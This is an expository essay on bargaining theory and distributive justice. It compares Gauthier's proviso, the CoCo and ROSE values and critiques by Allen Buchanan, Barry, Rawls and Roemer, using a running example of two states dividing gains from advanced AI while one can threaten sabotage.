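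### Why self-interested bargainers might refuse a coerced baseline

Gauthier also claimed that it would be rational even for people with no moral motives to insist on the proviso. He illustrated this with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend resources on keeping the slaves in line, and the slaves suffer the coercion. Both groups would gain if the coercion stopped and the slaves went on serving voluntarily, so they agree to end slavery on those terms. But once the masters have given up their means of coercion, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, since they accepted the terms only because the masters could coerce them.

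The masters could try to bring slavery back. Gauthier made a similar point against James Buchanan, whose account relies on the threat of a return to the natural distribution to make people keep the agreement. Gauthier considers this threat unreal because a return would benefit nobody. That is true compared with the agreement, but once the other side has stopped paying, the agreement is no longer available. In the earlier raiding example, Trailer gets 16 units by raiding and 10 by leaving Leader alone, so if Leader stopped paying, Trailer would do better to raid again.

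Gauthier's reply works better against pure sabotage, since Trailer would lose 5 of its 10 units in an attack. But Torek notes that even here, Gauthier's division rule seems to rely on the same kind of pressure, because bargainers concede partly out of fear that they won't reach an agreement. Gauthier also held that people can acquire a settled disposition to keep agreements, even when they would gain by breaking them. If so, it's hard to see why they couldn't also acquire a disposition to carry out threats.

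That disposition is central to Gauthier's main argument for fair terms. He assumed that people can judge one another's dispositions with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. Known cheats lose opportunities to cooperate, so people benefit from being trustworthy. But trustworthy people still have to decide which agreements to accept. Those who are broadly compliant will keep any agreement that leaves them better off than no cooperation, while those who are narrowly compliant will keep only agreements whose terms are fair or nearly fair. For Gauthier, terms are fair only if the starting position satisfies the proviso.

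Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, reconstructs the case for narrow compliance. If everyone were broadly compliant, some people would gain by holding out for the largest share of every deal, because the others would settle for very little. Narrowly compliant people don't invite this treatment, and in a society of them, nobody gains by demanding more than a fair share. If Trailer knows that Leader will refuse any terms that reward sabotage, Trailer can't get 42.5 units by threatening sabotage. It can get 25 by agreeing, 10 by walking away or 5 by attacking.

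### When refusing is too expensive

This works only if Leader's refusal deters the threat. If Trailer has already committed itself to attacking, Leader gets 20 units by refusing and 57.5 by giving in. The slaves in Gauthier's story are in an even weaker position, because they remain slaves if they turn down the masters' offer. People in a weak position may do better with a coerced deal than with no deal.

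Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman raised a general version of this objection, which Koons develops. Someone who refuses unfair deals loses every chance to cooperate with people who demand them, but one person's refusal barely reduces the number of such people. Those who accept unfair deals benefit when others' refusals discourage exploitation, without losing any chances to cooperate themselves. Koons represents this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both. If two people both hold out for fair terms, each gets 2. If both accept anything, each gets 1. If only one holds out, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by accepting anything, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

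As a repair, Koons proposes a stricter disposition to refuse cooperation with people who demand unfair terms, people who accept them, and anyone who fails to apply the same policy. Two people who both hold out now get 3 each, and two who both give in get 2 each. If only one holds out, that person gets 0 and the other gets 1. Holding out together is now stable, but so is giving in together. Koons expects rational people to coordinate on the better result, though a society that already tolerates unfair deals might struggle to reach it. Applied to states, the repair would require other countries to stop dealing with Leader because it had bought off Trailer. Few could do that if Leader had the most advanced AI.

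Gauthier did not expect people to insist on the proviso when it prevented a mutually beneficial agreement. In such cases, he asked only for the fairest terms that would still benefit both sides. A successful raider can therefore get more than the proviso allows. Suppose Leader and Trailer can agree only to stop the raids, which would leave them 70 units in total. The proviso would give Leader 60 and Trailer 10, but Trailer would have to receive at least the 16 it gets by raiding. If the full 100 units are available, fair terms give Trailer 25, which is more than it gets by raiding, so the proviso holds. Pure sabotage can't justify an exception, because it makes refusing an agreement less attractive to Trailer.

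### Does the proviso assume what it should prove?

Defenders of the threat point charge that other baselines are circular. This charge is especially awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general difficulty for contractarians, which is that if prior moral norms shape the agreement, it is unclear what the agreement contributes. Some contractarians try to show that rationality itself requires a fair starting point, or that self-interested people have strategic reasons to adopt one. Critics reply that assumptions such as placing the parties in symmetrical positions already have moral content.

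Lehning objects that rights in Gauthier's theory are what people bring to the bargaining table, although one would expect a theory of morals by agreement to derive them from the bargain. He suggests adding an earlier agreement on what each party may bring. Gauthier also offers an argument separate from the bargaining one, in which an ideal chooser knows everything about a society except which of its members she is. She too chooses the proviso, because she can't allow herself to gain at others' expense without allowing others to gain at hers. To Lehning, both arguments look more like begging the question than proof. He also finds it odd that Gauthier's bargainers keep their unequal talents but are all equally skilled at bargaining.

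Self-interest may not be enough to select a standard of fairness. Koons gives the example of two people who must agree on one of two standards. They get 3 and 2 under the first, 2 and 3 under the second, and nothing if each insists on a different one. Leader and Trailer face a similar problem. Leader can resolve to refuse any terms that reward sabotage, and Trailer can resolve to accept only terms that do. Their shared interest in an agreement doesn't settle which of them should back down. Koons thinks people tend to settle on whichever standard stands out, often because they have used it before. If so, they might adopt Gauthier's baseline because of precedent rather than because reason requires it.

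Koons argues that the more natural baseline is what each party would have if it left the agreement and faced the others with no rules against predation. One objection is that this would encourage everyone to prepare for predation to improve their bargaining position. Koons replies that the baseline could be hypothetical, with the parties estimating what each would achieve with its native abilities and vulnerabilities and ignoring anything it had invested in attack or defence. Trailer might then get some credit for having a large population, but none for a sabotage programme. This baseline is no less rational than Gauthier's, and it gives natural strength a role that it doesn't have under the proviso.

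The choice of baseline matters less when there are many parties. Koons reports that in later papers Gauthier capped each person's claim so that the others would get at least as much as they could by cooperating without that person. In a large society, each person's share then comes close to what they add, whichever baseline is used. A strong but unproductive member can't expect to leave the others worse off than they would be without it, since they could join forces to exclude or disarm it. When there are only two powers, Leader has no one to join forces with, so the choice of baseline still has its full effect.

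Gauthier changed his view more fundamentally in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer treated the agreement as a bargain between individual maximisers. On the new account, rational cooperators use every available mutual gain. They measure each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could gain from cooperation, and choose the outcome that makes the smallest of these proportions as large as possible. If Leader and Trailer would have 60 and 10 units without the benefits of cooperation, each could gain at most 30. The new rule gives each of them 15, so the shares are still 75 and 25, but the argument for accepting them is different. In 1986 Gauthier tried to show that even a self-interested maximiser would do better by accepting fair terms. The later argument relies on a different conception of rational action, so a Trailer that still reasons as a maximiser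 could accept the arithmetic and keep threatening sabotage to get the other 17.5 units.

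## Bargaining rules that ignore the power to destroy

Gauthier excluded sabotage with a moral rule about where bargaining starts. Another approach builds the exclusion into the bargaining solution by requiring that a party's share stay the same when it acquires new means of destruction. Leader and Trailer would then not have to agree first on which of Leader's 60 units are rightfully its own. Starting with a rule that rewards threats and rests on known assumptions makes it easier to see what a rule that ignores them has to give up.

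### The cooperative-competitive value

Adam and Ehud Kalai's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, applies to two parties who can make side payments. It divides each party's payoff into two parts. One part is the average of the two parties' payoffs, which both want to maximize. The other is half the difference between their payoffs, over which they compete because one side's gain is the other's loss. A party's CoCo value is half the largest joint payoff, plus half the difference it can secure when the two sides compete over it.

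In the running example, the largest joint payoff is 100, so each side starts with 50. In the contest, Trailer tries to maximize its own payoff minus Leader's, which is −50 if Trailer does nothing and −15 if it commits sabotage. Trailer therefore chooses sabotage in this imaginary contest and gets 50 minus 7.5 (half of 15), or 42.5 units. Nash's variable-threat model gives the same result, so here too a threat improves a party's share only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it hurts that party.

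*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends this value to any number of parties and uses it to measure the power to obstruct. In one example, a large number of people can produce something only if an official approves. The official's position is worth about a quarter of the total output. If refusing without good reason carries an expected penalty equal to half the lost output, the position is worth only about 6 per cent. The paper offers such figures as a measure of the temptation to demand bribes and as a guide to designing rules that reduce it. Accepting the figures does not require believing that the official is entitled to any of the output.

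### The condition that lets threats in

When both parties know all the payoffs, the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions. First, it divides the full payoff the parties can achieve together. Second, adding a fixed sum to one party's payoffs adds the same sum to its share. Third, a party that does better than the other in every outcome never gets the smaller share. Fourth, adding an option that only duplicates or mixes existing ones doesn't change the shares. Fifth, a party never loses by gaining an option. This condition, called monotonicity, closely resembles Nash's axiom that a player can't benefit from giving up strategies.

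A rule that ignores threats must break at least one of these conditions. Diffractor (2022), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, explained the CoCo value in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* but called it "a terrible idea" to automatically adopt a rule that encourages ever nastier threats. The next post in the series, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, argues for dropping the monotonicity condition.

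The argument uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If a car has no steering wheel through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. Once the driver has a wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

Similarly, if sabotage were Trailer's only alternative to cooperating, Leader might concede a great deal to avoid it. Monotonicity implies that Trailer must get at least as much when it can also leave Leader alone. But Leader can reasonably make concessions to a neighbour that can't help doing damage without agreeing to make them to one that could refrain.

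Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, defend monotonicity with a different example. Two neighbours share a lawn that one of them needs to water. Whoever waters it gets a benefit of 1 and the other gets 5, so if the other pays the waterer 2, each ends up with 3. Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks and the other waters the lawn without compensation. The neighbour with the broken sprinkler then gets 5 instead of 3, so each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Under the CoCo value, the neighbour who can still water gets 3 whether or not the other's sprinkler works.

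Kalai and Kalai add that their solution may seem wrong if the person watering owns the lawn and the neighbour only enjoys looking at it, since it would be odd to demand payment for watering one's own grass. The payoffs and options are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them must give the same result. This limits how far mathematics can replace moral judgements about ownership.

### A fallback that each side would choose for itself

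The first repair in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* keeps the equal division of the surplus but changes the disagreement point. Each side's fallback must be the action that gives it the highest payoff if talks fail, given the other side's fallback. Like Selten's test, this requirement rules out Trailer's sabotage and returns Trailer's share to 25.

Many games have several such pairs of fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them. Even when only one pair exists, a tiny change in Trailer's preferences can greatly change its share. Sabotage might gradually become more attractive to Trailer, perhaps because Trailer could claim some of the resources that Leader would lose. As long as sabotage is worth slightly less than 10 units to Trailer, its fallback is to do nothing and its share is 25. Once sabotage is worth slightly more than 10, its fallback changes to sabotage, Leader's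 disagreement payoff drops to 20, and Trailer's share jumps to about 45. Trailer would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much it would enjoy an attack.

Some readers of the post defended threat-based disagreement points. One argued that committing in advance to a harsh response is not absurd, since a party can choose whatever policy serves it best, including one it would regret having to carry out. Another suggested setting the disagreement point at whatever tends to happen when negotiations break down. That outcome would be hard to observe between two great powers that have never fought over advanced AI.

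### The destruction-button test

Diffractor's next proposal, the ROSE value, starts from a test of whether a bargaining rule is threat-resistant. The test gives every party buttons that destroy other parties' payoffs. The buttons may differ in strength, and a party can press them alongside any other action without reducing its own payoff. A rule is threat-resistant if adding these buttons changes nobody's share. The CoCo value fails this test, because a button that let Trailer destroy 40 units of Leader's payoff would raise Trailer's share by 20.

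In the simplest case, only one party acts, here Trailer, and the other can only pay. Trailer's cooperative act by itself yields 95 units for Leader and 5 for Trailer. As before, doing nothing yields 60 for Leader and 10 for Trailer, and sabotage yields 20 and 5.

Diffractor asks for a rule that meets five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it could secure without the other's agreement.
- Adding or removing an option that duplicates another changes nothing.
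- The parties reach the largest possible joint payoff.
- The acting party never loses by gaining options, and never gains by losing them.
- Adding costless destruction buttons changes nothing.

Only one division meets all five. The acting party gets the highest payoff it could obtain without a transfer from the other party, and the other party gets the rest. Trailer's best payoff on its own is the 10 units from doing nothing, so Trailer gets 10 and Leader gets 90. To reach this division, Trailer cooperates and Leader gives it 5 units, plus a token amount to make the offer attractive.

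The proof begins with an easier game and changes it step by step into the real one:

1. Suppose Trailer has only two options. It can cooperate, which yields 95 and 5, or press a special button that yields 90 for Leader and 10 for itself. Leader gets at least 90 in either case, Trailer can secure 10, and the total can't exceed 100. The shares must therefore be 90 and 10.
2. Now let Trailer also destroy any amount of either side's payoff at no cost. By the condition on destruction buttons, the shares stay at 90 and 10.
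3. Add the two real options that are still missing. Doing nothing has the same result as pressing the special button and destroying 30 of Leader's units. Sabotage has the same result as pressing the special button and destroying 70 of Leader's units and 5 of Trailer's. Both options duplicate something Trailer can already do, so the shares do not change.
4. Take away the special button and the power to destroy. Trailer has lost options, so it can't get more than 10. It can still secure 10 by doing nothing, so it can't get less. The largest joint payoff is still 100, which leaves 90 for Leader.

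The last step leaves Trailer with its original three options, so the original game must also give 90 and 10. The proof uses monotonicity for Trailer even though the CoCo value's monotonicity condition had to be dropped. This is consistent because the condition here applies only to the party that acts, and only when the other party can do nothing but pay. It doesn't apply to Chicken, where both parties act.

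If Trailer had no means of sabotage, it would still get 10. If sabotage itself gave Trailer 15 units, its best payoff on its own would be 15, so it would get 15. The harm to Leader doesn't affect Trailer's share in either case. The table compares Trailer's share under the rules discussed so far.

| Trailer's situation | CoCo value | Equal division from a self-chosen fallback | ROSE value, simple case |
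|---|---|---|---|
| It can't commit sabotage | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Sabotage would leave it with 5 units | 42.5 | 25 | 10 |
| Sabotage would leave it with 15 units | 47.5 | 47.5 | 15 |

The ROSE value and Gauthier's proviso differ in the last row. Under the ROSE value, a Trailer that profits from wrecking Leader's programme gets 5 units more than one that doesn't, although those units come from worsening Leader's position. James Buchanan's natural distribution likewise counts predation that benefits the predator. Compensating a party for a gain it forgoes is reasonable if the party was entitled to the gain. One reader of Diffractor's post thought the ROSE result perfectly reasonable, since a party that forgoes a gain of ten dollars should get ten dollars for it. But most people would not think that a householder owes ten dollars to a burglar who could have made that much from a break-in and stayed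 at home.

### When both sides can act

For two active parties, Diffractor considers what would happen if each in turn had the initiative. The party with the initiative commits to an action. It then asks the other to choose the response that maximizes the joint payoff, and offers just enough to match the most the other could get by responding in its own interest. The first party keeps the rest, which Diffractor calls its extractable surplus.

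The other party then proposes a move to the best outcome overall, guaranteeing the first party its extractable surplus and keeping the rest of the joint payoff. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value gives each party the average of its results from the two orders. This equals half the largest joint payoff, plus half the amount by which the party's own extractable surplus exceeds the other's.

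The formula has the same form as the CoCo value, but it uses extractable surplus instead of raw payoffs in the competitive part, which makes the destruction buttons useless. If Trailer has the initiative and presses a button that costs Leader 40 units whatever Leader does next, Leader will accept 40 units less, but the joint payoff also falls by 40, so the amount left for Trailer is unchanged. Under the CoCo value, the same button improves Trailer's position in the contest over the difference in payoffs.

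Diffractor proved that the general formula passes the button test, reaches the largest joint payoff and gives each party at least what it could secure alone. The formula's result also changes only slightly when the payoffs do, which avoids the sudden jump from 25 to 45. For two active parties, however, Diffractor did not find an equally convincing proof that no other rule meets the requirements. A version of the earlier argument works, but only under conditions Diffractor did not consider obvious enough. The claim that the mathematics determines a single threat-resistant rule therefore holds only when one side acts and the other pays.

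The sprinkler example shows a drawback of giving up monotonicity. With two working sprinklers, the neighbours are in identical positions and the ROSE value gives each of them 3. If one sprinkler breaks, only the other neighbour can act. She can get at most 1 on her own, so the ROSE value gives her 1 and gives the neighbour with the broken sprinkler 5. A neighbour can therefore gain 2 by breaking their own sprinkler, which is the result Kalai and Kalai warned about. Although the ROSE value removes the reward for acquiring a weapon, it can reward a party for losing the ability to help.

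### What is left for the producer

A commenter on LessWrong raised a related objection, asking how an honest baker could make a profit under the ROSE value. Once the bread is baked, the baker can either hand it to a customer or throw it away. Neither option is worth anything to him in itself, so the customer pays him a cent.

The commenter also suggested a partial answer. If the two make a deal before the baking, the baker can still avoid spending a dollar on ingredients, so the customer must offer him slightly more than a dollar. The baker no longer makes a loss, but the customer still gets almost the whole gain from the bread.

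Trailer is in the baker's position. Its cooperation raises the joint payoff from 70 to 100, and all 30 extra units go to Leader. Equal division from the walk-away point would have given Trailer half of them. So the rule removes the reward for contributing along with the reward for sabotage, and someone who objects only to threats may think it removes too much. A division is hardly just if it leaves a state with no more than it would have had on its own merely because that state contributes an act and the other side contributes a payment.

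The formula does give Trailer more if Trailer can make its cooperation depend on payment. Suppose Trailer sets up a system in advance that cooperates if Leader pays a stated sum and otherwise does nothing. If Trailer has the initiative, it can demand everything above the 60 units Leader would have without paying, and so gets 40. If Leader has the initiative, Trailer still gets 10. Trailer's average is 25, the same as under equal division from the walk-away point.

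### Threats with conditions attached

The same kind of commitment lets the power to sabotage affect the division again. Suppose the system attacks when Leader fails to pay, instead of doing nothing. Leader would have only 20 units if it didn't pay, so Trailer can demand 80 when it has the initiative. Trailer still gets 10 when Leader has the initiative, so its average is 45 units, slightly more than the 42.5 it gets under the CoCo value.

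Diffractor acknowledged this weakness and called the rule threat-resistant, not threat-proof. The destruction buttons in the test are unconditional, meaning that they lower Leader's payoff by the same amount whatever Leader does. A conditional threat lowers it only if Leader makes a choice the threatener opposes, and so changes which choice is best for Leader. But most threats between states are conditional, because a government that wants concessions says it will attack only if it doesn't get them.

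Diffractor argued that the damage is limited, because a conditional threat is rewarded in proportion to what the threatening party can get out of it, not how badly it would hurt the other side. This argument is strong when the target can respond only by choosing among a few fixed actions, because the threatening party can't get more than the best of those actions would give it. It is weaker when the target can respond with a payment of any size. In the example, each extra unit of harm that Trailer's system could do to Leader would add half a unit to Trailer's share, exactly as under the CoCo value.

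A rule that looks only at actions and payoffs has trouble banning conditional threats while allowing conditional offers. "I will cooperate if you pay me" and "I will attack unless you pay me" both make one party's conduct depend on the other's payment. They differ in what happens if no payment comes. Saying that nonpayment leaves Leader where it should have been in the first case, but worse off in the second, requires a view about where Leader should have been. The mathematical approach was supposed to avoid this question about baselines. Diffractor later reported a candidate rule that would deal with conditional threats, but said that much of it still needed checking.

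### Several solutions, and more than two parties

The results so far assume side payments. Without them, several divisions can satisfy the ROSE conditions in the same bargaining problem. Each is at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose the outcome, provided the loser may walk away. If the parties favour different divisions, they have a new bargaining problem. Diffractor suggested applying the rule to that smaller dispute, and then to whatever remains, expecting the amount at stake to shrink quickly. A commenter replied that a stubborn party could still threaten to wreck everything over the small amount left.

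The coin toss also changes the role of the disagreement point, which now limits how much each side can ask for, because the other side will walk away if asked for more. Making disagreement worse changes the outcome only if it loosens a limit that matters. In the running example, both limits matter. If Leader and Trailer can choose any division of the 100 units, the most each can ask for is what it would claim under Gauthier's rule, 90 for Leader and 40 for Trailer. The average of these two outcomes is 75 for Leader and 25 for Trailer. If failed talks automatically led to sabotage, Leader could ask for 95 and Trailer for 80, and the average would be 57.5 and 42.5. The ROSE value therefore excludes sabotage only if one describes it as something Trailer could do but would rather not. If one writes sabotage into the disagreement point, Trailer again gets the full reward for it.

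To extend the rule to three or more parties, Diffractor first treated each group of parties as a single player, but found cases in which a minor party got less than it could secure by leaving. Averaging over every order in which the parties could take the initiative solved that problem. No one has yet proved that a solution always exists when side payments are impossible.

### Related and later work

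The ROSE value seems to have remained an informal proposal. ProgramCrafter (2024) sketched two variants in the LessWrong post *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*. One averages over sequences in which a party may decide more than once, though it is unclear how to weight each sequence. The other drops the assumption that parties can transfer value without loss.

Formal research on the rule that rewards threats has gone further. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) extended the rule to parties with private information. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) applies similar principles to games played over many stages.

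Some academic work reduces the role of threats by other means. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining in which groups of parties can threaten to break away. In their solution, the agreement must give a group at least what it could get by leaving. Unlike a disagreement payoff, this minimum isn't subtracted before the parties divide the gains, so a group's outside prospects matter only if the agreement would otherwise give it less than this minimum.

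Other rules do not use a fixed disagreement point. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, assumes that a randomly chosen party picks the outcome if talks fail. *Random Extensive Form Games and its Application to Bargaining* (2015) derives a division from the set of possible agreements alone, by studying large games in which the parties take turns moving towards randomly drawn outcomes. If every division of the 100 units is possible, both approaches treat Leader and Trailer symmetrically, and each can expect 50. Trailer's sabotage and Leader's head start have no effect. But Leader would have 60 units if it walked away and Trailer did nothing, so it would have no reason to accept 50.

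## Allen Buchanan's critique: justice does not depend on what a party can contribute or destroy

The theories described so far disagree about which of Trailer's powers should count, but they all base Trailer's share on what the two states can do, alone or together. In "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that people's basic claims should not depend on such powers at all. His main target was Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004) reprints the central parts of Buchanan's article alongside an extract from Gauthier's book.

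### Two forms of reciprocity

Allen Buchanan uses "justice as reciprocity" to mean the view that people have a right to a share of social resources only if they contribute to cooperation, or at least could. He finds the idea in Epicurus and David Hume. Epicurus, the ancient Greek philosopher, held that justice arises from agreements not to harm one another, and that nothing is just or unjust towards animals that can't make such agreements. Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, speculated that creatures much like us, if they were powerless to harm us, could hope for our mercy but not expect justice. Buchanan calls the abilities to help and to harm "strategic capacities" because people who have them can use them to influence others who care only about themselves.

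In the self-interested form of the view, which Buchanan attributes to Gauthier, principles of justice are the terms of a bargain that each person accepts for their own benefit. Someone with nothing to offer therefore gets nothing. The fair form instead starts from the moral idea that people who benefit from what others put into a joint enterprise owe those others something in return, whether or not returning the benefit is in their own interest. But they owe this only to contributors, so people who cannot contribute are owed nothing under the fair form either.

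Under both forms of the view, someone whose disabilities make any contribution impossible from birth has no right to even the most basic support from a rich society. If contributions had to be actual and not just potential, healthy children would have no rights either until they produced more than they consumed. Gauthier extended the view to all moral rights. Allen Buchanan points out that using non-contributors in experiments on pain, or to test what bullets do to human tissue, would then violate nobody's rights. Gauthier saw at least part of the problem, writing that to speak of "productive lives" for handicapped people, when their care costs more than they could ever produce, "conceals an issue which, understandably, no one wants to face".

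Allen Buchanan objects only to justice as reciprocity, the view that people have no claims except those they gain by contributing. This view is easily confused with the much narrower claim that contribution can decide who is entitled to a particular good. For example, the members of a fishing cooperative may reasonably say that only those who helped with the catch have a claim to it, even if everyone also has a claim to enough to live on. Buchanan calls the alternative to justice as reciprocity subject-centred justice, on which basic claims rest on a person's needs or on capacities that have nothing to do with bargaining.

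### Who decides who can contribute

Someone willing to give up common moral beliefs might accept all these consequences. Allen Buchanan's main argument therefore concerns how people come to be contributors. Whether someone can contribute depends on the rules of cooperation as well as on the person. A mild intellectual disability combined with dyslexia may shut someone out of an economy that runs on contracts and written instructions, but it might not hinder them much in a band of hunter-gatherers. Modern societies bar people they class as incompetent from making contracts, buying and selling property, and sometimes marrying.

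People usually justify excluding the less capable from a framework of cooperation as a way to protect them. But the more capable also gain from it, because they can cooperate in more complex and productive ways without disruption. If they cared only about protection, they might choose simpler rules that more people could follow. People choose the framework, within natural and cultural limits, and their choice favours some interests over others, so Allen Buchanan concludes that the choice is itself a matter of justice. A theory that grants claims only to those who can contribute under the existing framework gives us no way to judge whether that framework wrongs the people it excludes.

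The same thing could happen to Trailer. Suppose Trailer's engineers do work that Leader needs, which yields the usual 100 units, divided 75 to 25. Leader could instead rebuild its economy around AI systems that replace the engineers. Leader would then have 95 units on its own, and Trailer would have 10. Leader gains 20 units from the change and Trailer loses 15. Leader could make up Trailer's whole loss and still have 80 units. But on the reciprocity view, Leader has no duty to do so and Trailer has no standing to complain that the change was unjust, because Trailer no longer contributes anything.

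A defender of reciprocity could reply that anyone who could contribute under some feasible framework should count as a potential contributor. That would include Trailer and many people whom modern economies exclude. It would still exclude anyone who couldn't contribute under any such framework, and it would not settle which framework to choose when different ones suit different people.

The argument is stronger against the fair form than against the self-interested one. People who care about fairness among contributors can hardly ignore whether some of them rigged the conditions for becoming one, but a consistent egoist can deny that the choice was unjust. To answer the egoist, Allen Buchanan has to rely on the judgement that deciding whose interests count more is "surely" a question of justice. Most people would share that judgement, but Gauthier set out to do without such judgements.

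### When the power to harm earns standing

Allen Buchanan separates Hume's version, in which standing comes from the power to harm, from the version based on contribution, though he thinks most of his objections apply to both. The two are hard to distinguish for a purely self-interested bargainer, because an agreement that spares Leader a loss of 40 units is worth as much to it as one that adds 40. If a party has standing because others gain by reaching an agreement with it, then the ability to wreck a data centre gives it standing just as the ability to build one does, and a people with neither ability has no claim to anything.

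Under the fair form, by contrast, Leader owes Trailer nothing for refraining from sabotage. Trailer contributes nothing by leaving Leader's data centres intact, just as a neighbour contributes nothing by not burning down your house. Leader may well owe Trailer something for the 30 units that Trailer's cooperation adds.

If a party's standing depends on its power to harm, a stronger party can remove that standing by disarming it. Leader could move its data centres deep underground and destroy Trailer's means of reaching them. Leader would then have no duties of justice towards Trailer, and Trailer could not object that disarming it had been unjust. Most people think that making someone helpless either leaves their claims unchanged or strengthens them.

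Gauthier's proviso seems to give the weak some security, since it forbids Leader to profit by seizing Trailer's 10 units, but it doesn't require Leader to share. Gauthier wrote that his theory has no place for duties that transfer benefits without increasing them. If Leader's output rose from 60 units to 1,000 without Trailer's help, Trailer would have no claim to the increase.

Even the protection against seizure applies only between parties who can hope to cooperate for mutual advantage. Suppose Trailer's cooperation would add only 1 unit to the 70 the two states already have. Under the proviso, Trailer keeps its 10 units and gets half of the extra one. If its cooperation would add nothing, the proviso no longer applies, and Gauthier's theory gives Leader no reason to leave Trailer even the 10. Trailer could therefore lose everything it has because its potential contribution fell by one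 unit. Gauthier acknowledged this in general terms, writing that among unequals "one party may benefit most by coercing the other", and that on his theory it would have no reason to refrain.

### Impartiality and the removal of bargaining advantages

The British philosopher Brian Barry drew a contrast that overlaps with Allen Buchanan's. According to *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010), Barry used the term "justice as mutual advantage" for an agreement among rational egoists of roughly equal power. None of them can dominate the rest, so each settles for keeping the rules as long as the others do. Barry rejected this view mainly because, when power is very unequal, the strong can dominate instead of cooperating, and they will accept only rules that leave them at least as well off as domination would.

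Barry preferred justice as impartiality, on which people choose principles from a point of view that gives bargaining advantages no influence. Allen Buchanan notes that Barry's principles still come from an agreement, whereas a subject-centred view, Buchanan's own category, needs none. Barry also argued that Hume and Rawls each inconsistently held both justice as impartiality and justice as mutual advantage. That would explain why Rawls's early paper condemned threat advantage but also assumed that the parties were nearly equal in power.

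In the part of his later *Restatement* that Farrelly reprints, Rawls explained why an agreement on principles has to exclude bargaining power more thoroughly than an ordinary contract does. Force and fraud invalidate any contract, and people making everyday agreements can also rely on existing institutions to keep the conditions fair. But an agreement about the basic institutions has no earlier institutions to keep it fair, so Rawls put the parties behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their wealth, strength and social position from them.

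He also distinguished the rational from the reasonable. People in a strong bargaining position may make a proposal that is rational, because it serves their ends, but unreasonable, because others could not be expected to accept it as fair. Leader's insistence on 75 units and Trailer's demand for 42.5 might both be rational but unreasonable in this sense.

One objection is that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls answered that the agreement is a thought experiment that helps people work out what follows from their convictions about fair conditions and acceptable reasons. This is a good answer for readers who already think power is the wrong kind of reason, but it gives no independent proof to those who disagree, because the veil of ignorance excludes bargaining power by design.

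Allen Buchanan counts Rawls's theory as subject-centred because it bases people's claims on their status as free and equal persons, not on their contributions, and he reports that Rawls confirmed this reading in conversation. Rawls might still not have given Trailer an equal share. As Lister notes, he did not extend his egalitarian principles to relations between peoples, though he thought peoples have duties not to harm one another and to help those in very bad conditions. An argument for equal shares between Leader's people and Trailer's therefore has to go further than Rawls did.

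### What the payoffs leave out

The economist John Roemer criticised the use of bargaining theory on different grounds in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). Scanlon's commentary in the same journal issue, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), reports Roemer's conclusion that principles of justice must take into account which goods people are dividing, and not only how much satisfaction the goods produce. A bargaining solution uses only payoffs, so it leaves out what the goods are.

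In the running example, Trailer's 10 units might leave its people without enough food or medicine, or comfortable but poorer than their neighbours. If the payoffs are the same, Nash's solution, starting from the walk-away point, gives Trailer 25 units in both cases. The number of people in each state makes no difference either.

Adding the missing information makes bargaining theory's answers less precise. According to Times Higher Education's *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a review of a later book by Roemer, Nash's solution is no longer the only one that fits the axioms once the theory includes richer information about satisfaction. Roemer then said that if the theory also recorded whether a food is essential to nutrition or merely nice to eat, no small set of clear and appealing axioms would single out one rule. Someone who puts needs back into the theory therefore has to weigh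 them without a formula that settles the matter.

Scanlon agreed with Roemer about bargaining theory but not about how to measure people's shares. Roemer had argued from axioms that any acceptable way of equalising resources also equalises welfare. He motivated one axiom with a story in which Bob gets less satisfaction than Andrea because of a hidden resource, his endorphin level. If such things count as resources, a fair division has to compensate for them. Scanlon replied that the axioms go well beyond what the story supports and include ideas that only someone already committed to equal welfare would accept.

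He proposed measuring shares by interests that people have in common even when their preferences differ, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion. If everyone has a fair opportunity to practise their religion, society doesn't owe extra compensation to those whose religion is demanding. This makes the idea that claims rest on needs somewhat more specific. A shortage of medicine among Trailer's people would carry far more weight than its government's strong desire for more territory.

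### An equal share for each person

Suppose 60 of every 100 people live in Trailer and 40 live in Leader. If each person has an equal claim, Trailer gets 60 of the 100 units. The table compares this division with the two from the original example.

| Division | Leader's share | Trailer's share | Units per person in Leader | Units per person in Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the walk-away point | 75 | 25 | 1.88 | 0.42 |
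| From the threat point | 57.5 | 42.5 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| Equal share per person | 40 | 60 | 1 | 1 |

Neither Trailer's power to destroy nor Leader's power to manage alone affects the calculation. Sabotage would bring Trailer closer to its equal share only because of the size of its population. If Trailer had 20 of every 100 people, its equal share would be 20 units. By using sabotage to get 42.5, it would take 22.5 units that belonged to Leader's people.

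The 60 units also depend on an assumption about equality that isn't part of Allen Buchanan's argument. His article is compatible with people having a right only to a minimal share. If everyone had a right to half a unit, Trailer would have to get at least 30 units and Leader at least 20. The walk-away division would be unjust because it falls 5 units short of these minimums, while the division from the threat point would meet them. Other principles would have to settle how to divide the remaining 50 units, and a guaranteed minimum doesn't rule out bargaining over them. A subject-centred theory would have to cover the division of everything, not just the minimum shares, to exclude bargaining power altogether.

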